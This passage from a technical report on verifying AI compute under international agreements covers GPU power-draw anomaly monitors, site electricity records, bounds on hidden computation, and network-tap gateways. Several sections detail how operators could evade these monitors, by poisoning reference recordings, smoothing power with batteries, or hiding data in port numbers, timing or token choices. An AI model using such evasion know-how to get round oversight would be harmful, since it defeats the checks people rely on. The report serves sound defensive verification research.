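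Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with a similar probe, at about 200,000 readings per second. The declared work was idling and the two stages of inference with a small language model (reading prompts and generating the answer one token at a time). Kimpson trained an isolation forest on this work. The algorithm repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random and counts the splits needed to separate each window from the rest. An unusual window takes few splits and gets a high score.

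Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of the windows in a separate set of declared recordings scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

In the main test, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes in a day's recordings of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, calculated from the 141 episodes that began when no alarm was on. An alarm was already on when the other 47 began, probably because of an earlier episode.

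The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generating tokens for only 0.475 hours, or less than half an hour. There were no false alarms in that half-hour, but a monitor with a fairly high false-alarm rate could have been lucky. If false alarms occur at random, the highest hourly rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of seeing none is

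$$F = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{0.475} \approx 6.3$$

That would be about one false alarm every ten minutes on a single chip. Kimpson could not measure the false-alarm rate for prompt reading because the test day included no separate recordings of it.

An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. It flagged every window of a run that did all the arithmetic of training but discarded each weight update and so produced no trained model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation. For a chip, the inquiry could begin with the job record and, if the operator's explanation is doubtful, continue with a re-run of the declared work.

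A classifier that had also learned from examples of training detected all 188 episodes too, but raised three false alarms in the half-hour of token generation. Kimpson found a larger problem when testing detectors rebuilt from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. One that had learned from disguised training labelled every window of prompt reading as training. Another, which had not, mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of those windows but missed one hidden training run completely. The comparison isn't exact, because Kimpson's equipment was different and the rebuilt detector was only 91 per cent accurate even on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings. Still, a classifier's published accuracy may not hold for an operator's particular workloads.

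### When the reference recordings are wrong

Kimpson's method uses one set of reference recordings to train an isolation forest on normal behaviour and another to determine the alarm threshold. The operator controls the chip while the inspectors record it, so the operator may be able to corrupt either set. Inspectors can also leave a workload out of the recordings by mistake.

Suppose the threshold set contains 100 windows with scores up to 0.62, and the threshold is the score that only the top 5 per cent exceed. Adding ten windows that score 0.75 raises the threshold to 0.75, because they make up more than 5 per cent of the enlarged set. Hidden training that scores 0.70 then no longer causes an alarm. The declared work still scores below the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm and seems to be working well.

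Kimpson observed the same effect after removing idling and prompt reading from the learning set while leaving idling in the threshold set. The unfamiliar idle windows got high scores and raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes. Here are the results for this and other faults:

| Fault in the reference recordings | Effect on detection | Alarms on declared work | Would a test with known training reveal it? |
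|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 episodes detected | One in 8.8 hours | No fault to find |
| Idling and prompt reading missing from both sets | Almost constant alarm makes the monitor useless | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | No test needed, because the alarms reveal it |
| Idling and prompt reading missing from the learning set, idling present in the threshold set | No episodes detected | None | Yes: it flags only 0.17% of known training |
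| Training makes up about 5% of the threshold set | One hidden run missed completely | None | Probably not: it still flags over 99% of ordinary training |
| Training makes up 7% of the learning set | One kind of training missed completely | None | Only if the test uses that kind |

A verifier can test the monitor by running a training job on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. A monitor that passes may still miss hidden training whose current is closer to that of declared work, so some test jobs should resemble the declared work as closely as possible.

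Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recordings and make sure no training takes place during them. How to do this is an open problem, though the verifier could perhaps start the chip with software it has inspected and disconnect everything else. Baker and colleagues propose recording permitted work on the verifier's own chips. This avoids the problem, but recordings from the verifier's chips then have to match the current of different chips.

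The recordings also have to cover several days. In an exploratory check with a shorter reference and a different alarm rule, using a reference recorded on one day led the method to flag 29 per cent of the token generation on other days. An operator who serves many models would have to declare and record far more workloads than Kimpson's three, and nobody has tested how well the method works with that many.

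### Whom the verifier has to trust

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | Nine of the chip's own counters | Probe on the supply cable | Probe on the supply cable |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs in a server | One H200 | One H200 |
| What the detector learns from | Training, inference and other work | Training, inference and other work | Declared work only |
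| Meaning of an alarm | Training | Training | Undeclared work |
| Who could falsify the evidence | Whoever controls the server's software | Whoever can reach the probe | Whoever can reach the probe or corrupt the reference recordings |

Cloud providers can already use counters to learn what their customers are doing, because customers cannot alter the readings. If a customer splits a forbidden training run among several providers, each provider could report which jobs looked like training, whatever the customer had named them, and a regulator could compare the reports.

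Counters are much weaker evidence when the operator being checked owns the machines. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a verifier would need. Software must not be able to alter the readings on their way out of the chip. The chip must sign the readings together with a fresh random number, so the operator can't replay old ones. The verifier also needs proof that the monitoring program is the approved version.

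A probe removes the need to trust the operator's software, but someone has to open the server, attach the probe and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous monitoring on site. The verifier can't save much work by putting probes on a random sample of chips. A sample works well in a surprise inspection, but an operator can see where a permanent probe is and keep forbidden work off that chip. The verifier would have to put a probe on every chip or move the probes around without warning.

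A cheaper solution might be to use counters everywhere and check them with a few trusted meters. Rahman and Tajdari tried something like this on a desktop computer, comparing the GPU's reported power with the readings of a smart plug at the wall. For undisguised work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. A replayed recording of the counter readings would also have to match the meter. During some disguised runs, the plug also recorded extra power use by the computer's main processor, which the GPU's counters don't measure.

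### What a 3 per cent false-positive rate means for 10,000 chips

If a verifier used Rahman and Tajdari's classifier at a site with 10,000 chips, none of which was running training, the false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent would mean about 306 chips wrongly flagged in every 30-second window. That is about 880,000 false flags a day.

If some chips are secretly training, the chance that a flagged chip is one of them depends on how many there are. Let $t$ be their share of all chips. With the classifier's detection rate of 98.9 per cent, Bayes' theorem gives

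$$P(\text{training} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.989\,t}{0.989\,t + 0.0306\,(1 - t)}$$

For one 30-second window at the site, this means:

| Chips secretly training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |

In the experiment, 97 per cent of flags were correct, but more than half of the runs were training. At a site that is supposed to run only inference, most flags could be wrong even if the classifier were just as accurate.

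The total number of flags is more informative than any one flag. When 100 chips are training, the total rises from about 306 to 402, too large an increase to be chance if the errors are independent. But a site with no training and a false-positive rate of 4 per cent would produce 400 flags. The verifier therefore has to know the false-positive rate for that site's own workloads quite precisely.

Waiting for repeated flags also helps. If errors in successive windows were independent, almost no chip doing permitted work would ever be flagged ten times in a row, while a chip used for training would be about 90 per cent of the time. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a permitted job that looks like training in one window will probably look like it in the next. In the worst case, the same 306 chips would be flagged all day.

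There is a more careful way to combine windows in Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. For each five-minute window, they calculate $p$, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that look at least as much like training. They convert it to

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and multiply together the values of $e$ from all windows so far. An ordinary window with $p = 0.5$ multiplies the running product by 0.71, while a suspicious one with $p = 0.01$ multiplies it by 5. The alarm goes off when the product exceeds 1,000, which five such suspicious windows in a row would achieve. On innocent work, $e$ averages no more than about 1, and the probability that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

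Kimpson and colleagues simulated 2,000 training-free days and got three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. A verifier who applied the test separately to 10,000 chips could expect at most about ten false alarms, few enough to investigate. The limit holds only if innocent windows are independent of one another and resemble the 5,000 used for comparison.

### From one chip to a data centre

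None of the three experiments used more than one server, though training may be easier to recognise on more chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single A100 drew about 370 watts and that this varied by only a few watts with the rhythm of training, because a lone chip never pauses to exchange results with others.

The researchers tested larger sites only in simulation. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from the power draw of the whole data centre, using five-minute windows and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This required a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. Against the hardest disguise, the method detected 87 per cent of runs within a day. Nobody has yet confirmed these results with an external meter at a real site. The researchers also simulated inference with their own model,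 which they have not compared with measured power data.

Some permitted work has a rhythm similar to that of training. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference and programs that send requests at regular intervals. The power-management circuits of their A100 also produced a regular cycle of about two to three seconds whenever the load varied. The team suggests keeping a list of known false signals for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors.

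A flat power reading doesn't rule out training either, because operators may smooth their demand to avoid sudden swings, which can damage equipment and destabilise the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes smoothing software that completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power demand.

The experiments also used models that were small compared with the largest models. Kimpson's had 168 million parameters, about 1/2,400 as many as the largest Llama 3 model, and Gargiulo and Kulp's had at most 21 billion. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion parameters. All three experiments used only Nvidia chips, so the results may not apply to chips from Google or Huawei.

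Many agreements would allow some training, for example runs below a compute limit. An operator could then answer an alarm by showing that it had declared a small training job on that chip. The alarm would not reveal whether the chip was working on that job or on part of a much larger one. To find out, the verifier would need to re-run the declared job or estimate how much computation took place, which power readings alone constrain only loosely, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

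## Facility power records: how much computation a meter can confirm or exclude

An electricity supplier's meter readings never pass through the operator's hands, but the operator has more control over some of a building's other records:

| Record | Who holds it | What it contains | Can the operator alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and main meter | Electricity supplier | Energy entering the site, often hour by hour | Not the supplier's copy |
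| Fuel bills for on-site generators | Gas or diesel supplier | Fuel used to make electricity | Not the supplier's copy |
| Substation meter | Supplier or operator, whichever owns the substation | Power for part or all of the site | Only if it controls the meter |
| Row and rack meters | Operator | Power for groups of servers | Yes, unless the verifier owns or seals them |
| Cooling logs | Operator | Water flow, temperatures, heat removed | Yes |
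| Permits | Local authority | Planned generators, turbines and buildings | Not after filing, but it supplied the information |
| Satellite images | Image company or government | Buildings and outdoor equipment on known dates | No, but it can hide equipment |

The supplier's meter is probably the best of these sources for a domestic regulator. It is less useful against a state that controls its electricity companies, and it misses any power that a site generates itself. Satellite images don't depend on anyone's cooperation, but they can't show how much the operator used the equipment they reveal.

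Electricity suppliers' records can also help find an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for high demand that changes little between day and night. At 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, few customers fit that pattern, but they include smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines as well as data centres. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. At 100 kilowatts, the site would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The supplier can therefore provide a list of addresses to investigate, but cannot tell which contain AI chips.

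### Estimating a site's capacity from outside: Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI owns its chips and shares them with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming software. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page last updated in August 2026, estimates its IT power at 946 megawatts. IT power is the most the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gave the same figure in November. By then, a site in New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 with 1,037 megawatts.

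According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers have two main ways to estimate IT power. They can count the cooling units in satellite images and estimate each unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. Or, if they know how many chips a site has, they can use

$$\text{IT power} = \text{chips} \times \text{server power per chip} \times 1.14$$

where the 1.14 allows for other computing equipment. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable, but it seldom has the chip count.

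The headline estimate for Colossus 2, 946 megawatts, seems to come from SpaceX's own figures. The company's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, lists two clusters of 110,000 chips each, using 210 and 220 megawatts, and describes an expansion of at least 220,000 chips and more than 400 megawatts. Together these make about 830 megawatts, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946. The outside evidence is the cooling equipment, which Epoch AI thinks could support about 850 megawatts, and the gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which could supply about 900. All three figures are within about 10 per cent of one another, so the company is unlikely to have exaggerated greatly.

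Most sites have no such filing. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for 946 megawatts would mean a range of about 680 to 1,320. The cooling model can be much more accurate than this. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But it gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin when the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings, because they have no obvious outdoor fans.

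Other people can check much of Epoch AI's work, because its method and many of its sources are public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts this work with SemiAnalysis' private model, but notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

The dates of the images may be more useful to a verifier than the total. Epoch AI estimates from the images that Colossus 2 had about 239 megawatts of IT power in January 2026, 490 in April and 946 in mid-June. If SpaceXAI claimed to have trained a model there on 300,000 chips in January, the images would contradict the claim, because the site did not yet have enough cooling equipment for that many chips.

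A site's capacity is weak evidence of whether a particular run took place. Epoch AI puts the site's peak at $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At 20 per cent of that rate, the chips would reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in a little over six hours. An error of a factor of 1.4 would put the time between four and a half and nine hours, which makes no practical difference to a regulator. The site also has at least three users, and an outsider cannot tell how they divide its capacity.

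### From chips to a monthly electricity total

A verifier with access to the meter can compare actual consumption with the declaration. Suppose an operator declares that 100,000 H100s were busy for 30 days. Each needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and cooling and electrical losses might raise this to 1.4. The site should then have used

$$100{,}000 \times 1.4\ \text{kW} \times 720\ \text{h} \approx 100{,}000\ \text{MWh}$$

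A much lower reading would refute the declaration. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts idle demand at 20 to 25 per cent of full power. At 25 per cent, the site would use about 25,000 megawatt-hours in a month without computing anything. If the supplier delivered only 40,000 megawatt-hours, the chips can't have been busy for most of the month.

A high reading is harder to interpret, partly because the verifier has to know how efficient the building is. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI reports an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025, and cites an industry survey that found 1.44 for large data centres generally. At a site drawing 140 megawatts, a PUE of 1.09 leaves 128 megawatts for computing and a PUE of 1.44 leaves 97. The difference could power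 about 25,000 H100s, so an operator with efficient cooling could hide that many by claiming its cooling was only average.

Measurements over several months would remove most of this uncertainty. Suppose the verifier knows the site well enough to predict its monthly total to within 3 per cent. These are some changes the operator might not have declared:

| Undeclared change | Extra power | Rise in monthly total |
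|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips declared idle are busy | 21 MW | 18% |
| 10,000 additional H100s are busy | 14 MW | 10% |
| 1,600 chips listed as "under repair" are busy | 2.2 MW | 1.6% |
| One run like BLOOM's | 0.15 MW | 0.1% |
| Training replaces inference on the same chips | Little or none | About 0% |

The verifier would notice the first two and miss the others. The figure for BLOOM, about 3,600 kilowatt-hours per day of training, comes from Ansari. The last row is the most difficult for the verifier because it needs no extra equipment, and training and inference need similar amounts of power.

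A rack meter would easily show whether chips listed as "under repair" were running, since a server switched off for repair should draw no power. Operators usually own the rack meters and could falsify the readings, but the readings from all the racks, plus cooling and losses, should add up to the electricity supplier's total. An operator that understated its rack readings by 2.2 megawatts would leave a gap of that size, though it might attribute so small a gap to transformer losses. The verifier would therefore do better to install some rack meters of its own.

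### What the timing of the demand adds

The supplier's hourly readings contain more evidence than the monthly total. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that, at hourly resolution, the power demand of training resembles that of a large factory running steadily. When the scheduler leaves many chips idle, demand can fall to the idle level within seconds and recover just as fast.

This makes interruptions visible. If a run that occupies a whole site stops for ten minutes and demand drops to 25 per cent, the average for that hour falls by 12.5 per cent. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped about once every three hours. An operator with a similar history could show the verifier its scheduler log, and the verifier could look for the longer stops in the supplier's readings. This check would take little work because both sides already keep the records. It would work less well at a site with many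 jobs, where one stop barely changes the total.

Detecting the rhythm of the training steps requires a much faster meter. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported one from simulations. Their results also show that a detector has to allow for drift in the rhythm. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm typically strayed by 0.4 steps per second. Their method, which follows the rhythm as it changes, still found all of the runs with that much drift.

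The verifier would probably have to install its own meter, because detection fell to 33 per cent with one reading per second. The meter's location also matters, because batteries between it and the chips can supply extra power during each burst of computing and recharge during each pause, so the meter shows a flat line. Colossus 2 has a large battery facility, though that alone doesn't suggest concealment. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the batteries and the chips, or measuring the batteries directly, since batteries that hide training would have to charge and discharge in time with it.

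Hiding the rhythm can also increase the computation a training run needs. In a small test with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise that best evaded detection required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Nobody has tested this on large models, but if it holds for them, an operator that hides the rhythm also has to hide almost twice as much computation.

### Why one reading fits many amounts of computation

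Even a verifier who can tell that training took place may need to know how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple model of a chip's power use:

$$P = rF + P_0$$

A chip's power draw is $P = rF + P_0$, where $r$ is the energy per operation, $F$ is the number of operations per second, and $P_0$ is the overhead, the power the chip would draw without computing anything. If $r$ and $P_0$ were fixed, the verifier could calculate $F$ from $P$.

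Neither the energy per operation nor the overhead is fixed. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, the location of the data and the chip's voltage. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured values from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the highest was about 25 times the lowest. With 16-bit numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, which means one joule could power from about 460 billion to 910 billion operations. The overhead was also uncertain by about 41 watts, partly because it depended on whether the chip had just finished heavy work.

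Monitoring for longer averages out random errors in the meter, but it does not solve this problem, because the operator still controls the number format and the data.

Kimpson and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could have done in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format:

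$$\beta = \frac{\text{largest hidden computation}}{\text{declared-format capacity}}$$

A β of 0.5 means the operator could have done half a machine's worth of additional work without contradicting the meter. The definition assumes that the declared work ran. A power meter can't confirm that, so the verifier has to establish it another way, such as by re-running part of the work.

Two limits determine β. The first is energy. A fair verifier must allow for the most energy that the declared work could have needed. If the work actually needed less, the difference could have powered something else. As a share of capacity, this gives

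$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,F_{\max}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, $\Delta P_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead, and $F_{\max}$ is the chip's peak rate. This limit rises with $h$ because more declared work makes hidden operations harder to detect.

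The second is capacity, because hidden work also needs time on the chip:

$$\beta_{\text{capacity}} = (1 - h)\,\gamma$$

$\gamma$ is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared format. On an A100 it is 2 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. This is why β can be greater than 1.

The lower limit applies. These are the results for an A100 with declared 16-bit work:

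| Share of capacity in declared use | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is 1.16, when the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity, which is close to the utilisation of an ordinary large training run such as Llama 3's. The formula is probably too pessimistic there, because it treats the other 58 per cent as free time in which hidden work could run at peak speed. In a real training run, the chips spend much of that time waiting for data and for other chips, and a second job would slow the first one down.

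The formula also assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most helpful to the operator at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much hidden work a real A100 could do. They compared runs that did only the declared work with runs that did the same declared work plus hidden computation, using about the same total energy. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity without failing the verifier's test. The declared work in that case used about 22 per cent of capacity, and at that level the formula allows hidden work of 0.72. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

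### Narrowing the range

The 1.16 already assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. With more information or stronger assumptions, β falls. Each row here keeps the conditions above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| Its energy per operation, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
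| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two measured language-model blocks | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. Voltage changes with clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this alone can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Without the clock speed, β stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues don't know of any method ready for use that would let an outside verifier learn the clock speed, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

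The figure of 0.34 also depends on how closely the verifier's chips match the operator's. Measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent. The mismatch might be much larger if the verifier's chips came from a different manufacturer, and in one such scenario β is about 0.54.

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the adversary is doing useful work. The operations that use the least energy on an A100 multiply zeros, at about 0.51 picojoules each, and produce nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also measured blocks from a real language model running on ordinary text, and the configuration that used less energy needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. But they tested only two configurations and do not claim that all useful work needs this much energy.

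If the verifier assumes only that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, β is 0.66, or 0.23 if the verifier has also re-run the declared work at a known clock speed. The 16-bit assumption may be reasonable for an A100 but would be risky for an H100, since developers such as DeepSeek already train largely in 8-bit numbers.

### The same limits at 100,000 chips

At their 16-bit peak, the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform about $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 30 days. If the A100 results applied to them, the meter would leave room for this much hidden computation:

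| β | Hidden computation in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 1.16 (worst case) | $3.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| 0.41 (demonstrated) | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| 0.34 (declared work re-run at a known clock speed) | $8.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 0.059 (all conditions met) | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

Even the last figure is above the EU's threshold and more than four times the computation in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

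This is an extrapolation from single chips of an older model, and the uncertainty at a real site could be larger. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the A100's own counter, whereas a site meter also includes cooling and conversion losses, which would make the overhead less certain. An operator with many chips can also choose how to spread the declared work among them, and nobody has yet adapted the formula to account for this.

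The same extrapolation suggests that, in the worst case, power accounting could exclude a hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP within 30 days only at sites with fewer than about 3,400 H100s. The limit would rise to about 66,000 H100s if all the conditions were met. Colossus 2, which has computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, is far above both limits.

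## Recording a cluster's network traffic: designs that do not rely on the operator's logs

A network tap, a device that copies everything passing through a cable, could provide a detailed record that the operator did not write. Prompts, training data and finished models have to enter or leave a cluster, and they normally do so through optical fibre. Power records can't show which model a site trained, and although the scheduler log may name the model, the operator writes that log.

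Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes how a verifier could use such copies without seeing the operator's secrets. It is a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also proposed the treaty with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The design is meant for two rival states, each cooperating with its own companies. Cankaya thinks most rules cannot be enforced using only totals such as training compute, and so wants a record detailed enough to identify each pass through a model.

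### One request, from the cable to the verdict

A customer's question to a language model enters the cluster through a fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. The fibre also carries logins, file transfers and other customers' requests. A tap on the fibre does not distinguish between them. It divides all the traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and hashes each group. It sends the verifier only the hashes, as commitments.

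A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the operator the same hashes. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. Both sides record when each hash arrives. The tap adds no timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide information in their last digits. The operator keeps the plain data and can write a manifest listing what each range of hashes represents, such as an answer to a prompt or a file download.

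Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into a sealed environment, a small group of isolated computers inside its own data centre. The operator also supplies what the computers need to run the model again, including its weights, the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. The computers check the data against the hashes, reassemble the request and the answer, rerun the declared model and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They also check whether the request broke any rule. They release only the hashes they checked if everything is in order, and otherwise identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

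The sample can be small however large the cluster is, because 3,000 random checks give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record if one in 1,000 is false. But Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so at that rate it could still process 17 million undeclared or forbidden ones daily.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed environment. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the fleet's requests broke the rules. These proofs cover running a model, which is much easier to prove than training one.

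### Working without a chip that both sides trust

A simpler system would use one processor that both states trust, but Cankaya considers this close to impossible. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no components and is very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

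In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own processors, and they jointly inspect only the optical parts that connect them. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. A data diode lets light through in only one direction, so the verifier can send a challenge into the sealed environment without receiving anything back through that fibre.

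The light from the verifier's tap could still carry a hidden message in its brightness or timing. To prevent this, the operator converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and sends it on at times the operator chooses. This step could let the operator alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the converted signal to the verifier's device for comparison with the original.

The sealed environment contains at least three sets of computers from different supply chains. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves unless their results agree. The trusted computers have to be simple to be secure, which makes them too slow to run a large model. Each party can therefore connect its trusted computer to ordinary AI chips, which it doesn't have to trust. The trusted computer gives those chips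 the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so a sabotaged chip can't pass the test by copying it.

### The secure gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the tap in more detail. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative issued the paper on 28 April 2026. The website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper for 2026, and the paper's footer places it in the conference proceedings. But it may have been a workshop paper, because workshop authors often use the same template.

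The proposed Secure Gateway Device sits on every link between the cluster and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and removes messages that someone could hide in the way the data travels. For example, a computer that opens a connection chooses a port number for it. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 can convey one bit, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.

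Whoever controlled the random numbers could also use them to send messages. The operator and the verifier therefore each commit to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. One link at the edge of a data centre typically carries up to 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for materials.

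Their other figures are estimates for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that does nothing but answer customers, with each chip producing 2,000 tokens per second:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output of the cluster | 200 million tokens per second |
| Outgoing data, at 200 bytes per token | 40 gigabytes per second |
| Plain data the operator stores in a year | 1,260 petabytes |
| Hashes the verifier stores in a year | 200 petabytes |
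| Hard drives for the operator's data | About €22.5 million |

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the storage would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the data centre. The estimate is pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte message and has its own hash. Bundling tokens could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. But the estimate covers only the drives, not servers, electricity or spare copies.

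Bundling is also necessary for confidentiality. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and match each recorded hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for every 100 packets.

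The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If re-execution has to tolerate small differences between chips, an operator can sometimes choose between two tokens that would both pass the check, and use those choices to send a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that comes to about 40 megabits per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about one kilobit a day.

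Exact re-execution would close most of this gap. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding during inference. The demonstration used a 4-billion-parameter model, and Cankaya has not yet optimised the software for speed.

The gateway paper leaves others to design the sealed environment, decide which workloads break a rule, guard the building and look for undeclared data centres. Its design places no limit on hidden messages coming in. Most importantly for training, the design covers only the links to the outside world, so it makes the results of secret work hard to send out but doesn't directly stop the work.

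### What the tap would record of a training run

Training produces much less outside traffic than serving customers. At about four bytes of text per token, Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens take up some 62 terabytes, which a single 100-gigabit link could deliver in an hour and a half. The finished weights, about 810 gigabytes, could leave over the same link in just over a minute. During the weeks in between, the chips mostly exchange data with one another and with nearby storage.

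Cankaya gives two ways to handle this. One is to draw the monitored boundary around everything the run uses, possibly the whole cluster. The other is to also tap the links between the chips and the links to storage, which carry so much data that the verifier would probably have to record random samples of it.

The first option can provide unusually good evidence that training took place if the verifier first makes sure that the cluster contains no models. Cankaya suggests filling the cluster's memory and disks with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it, which takes tens of minutes for memory and hours for disks. If a finished model later leaves through the tap and never came in, someone must have produced it inside the cluster. An operator that wanted to pass off a copied model as its own would have to bring the copy in through the tap.

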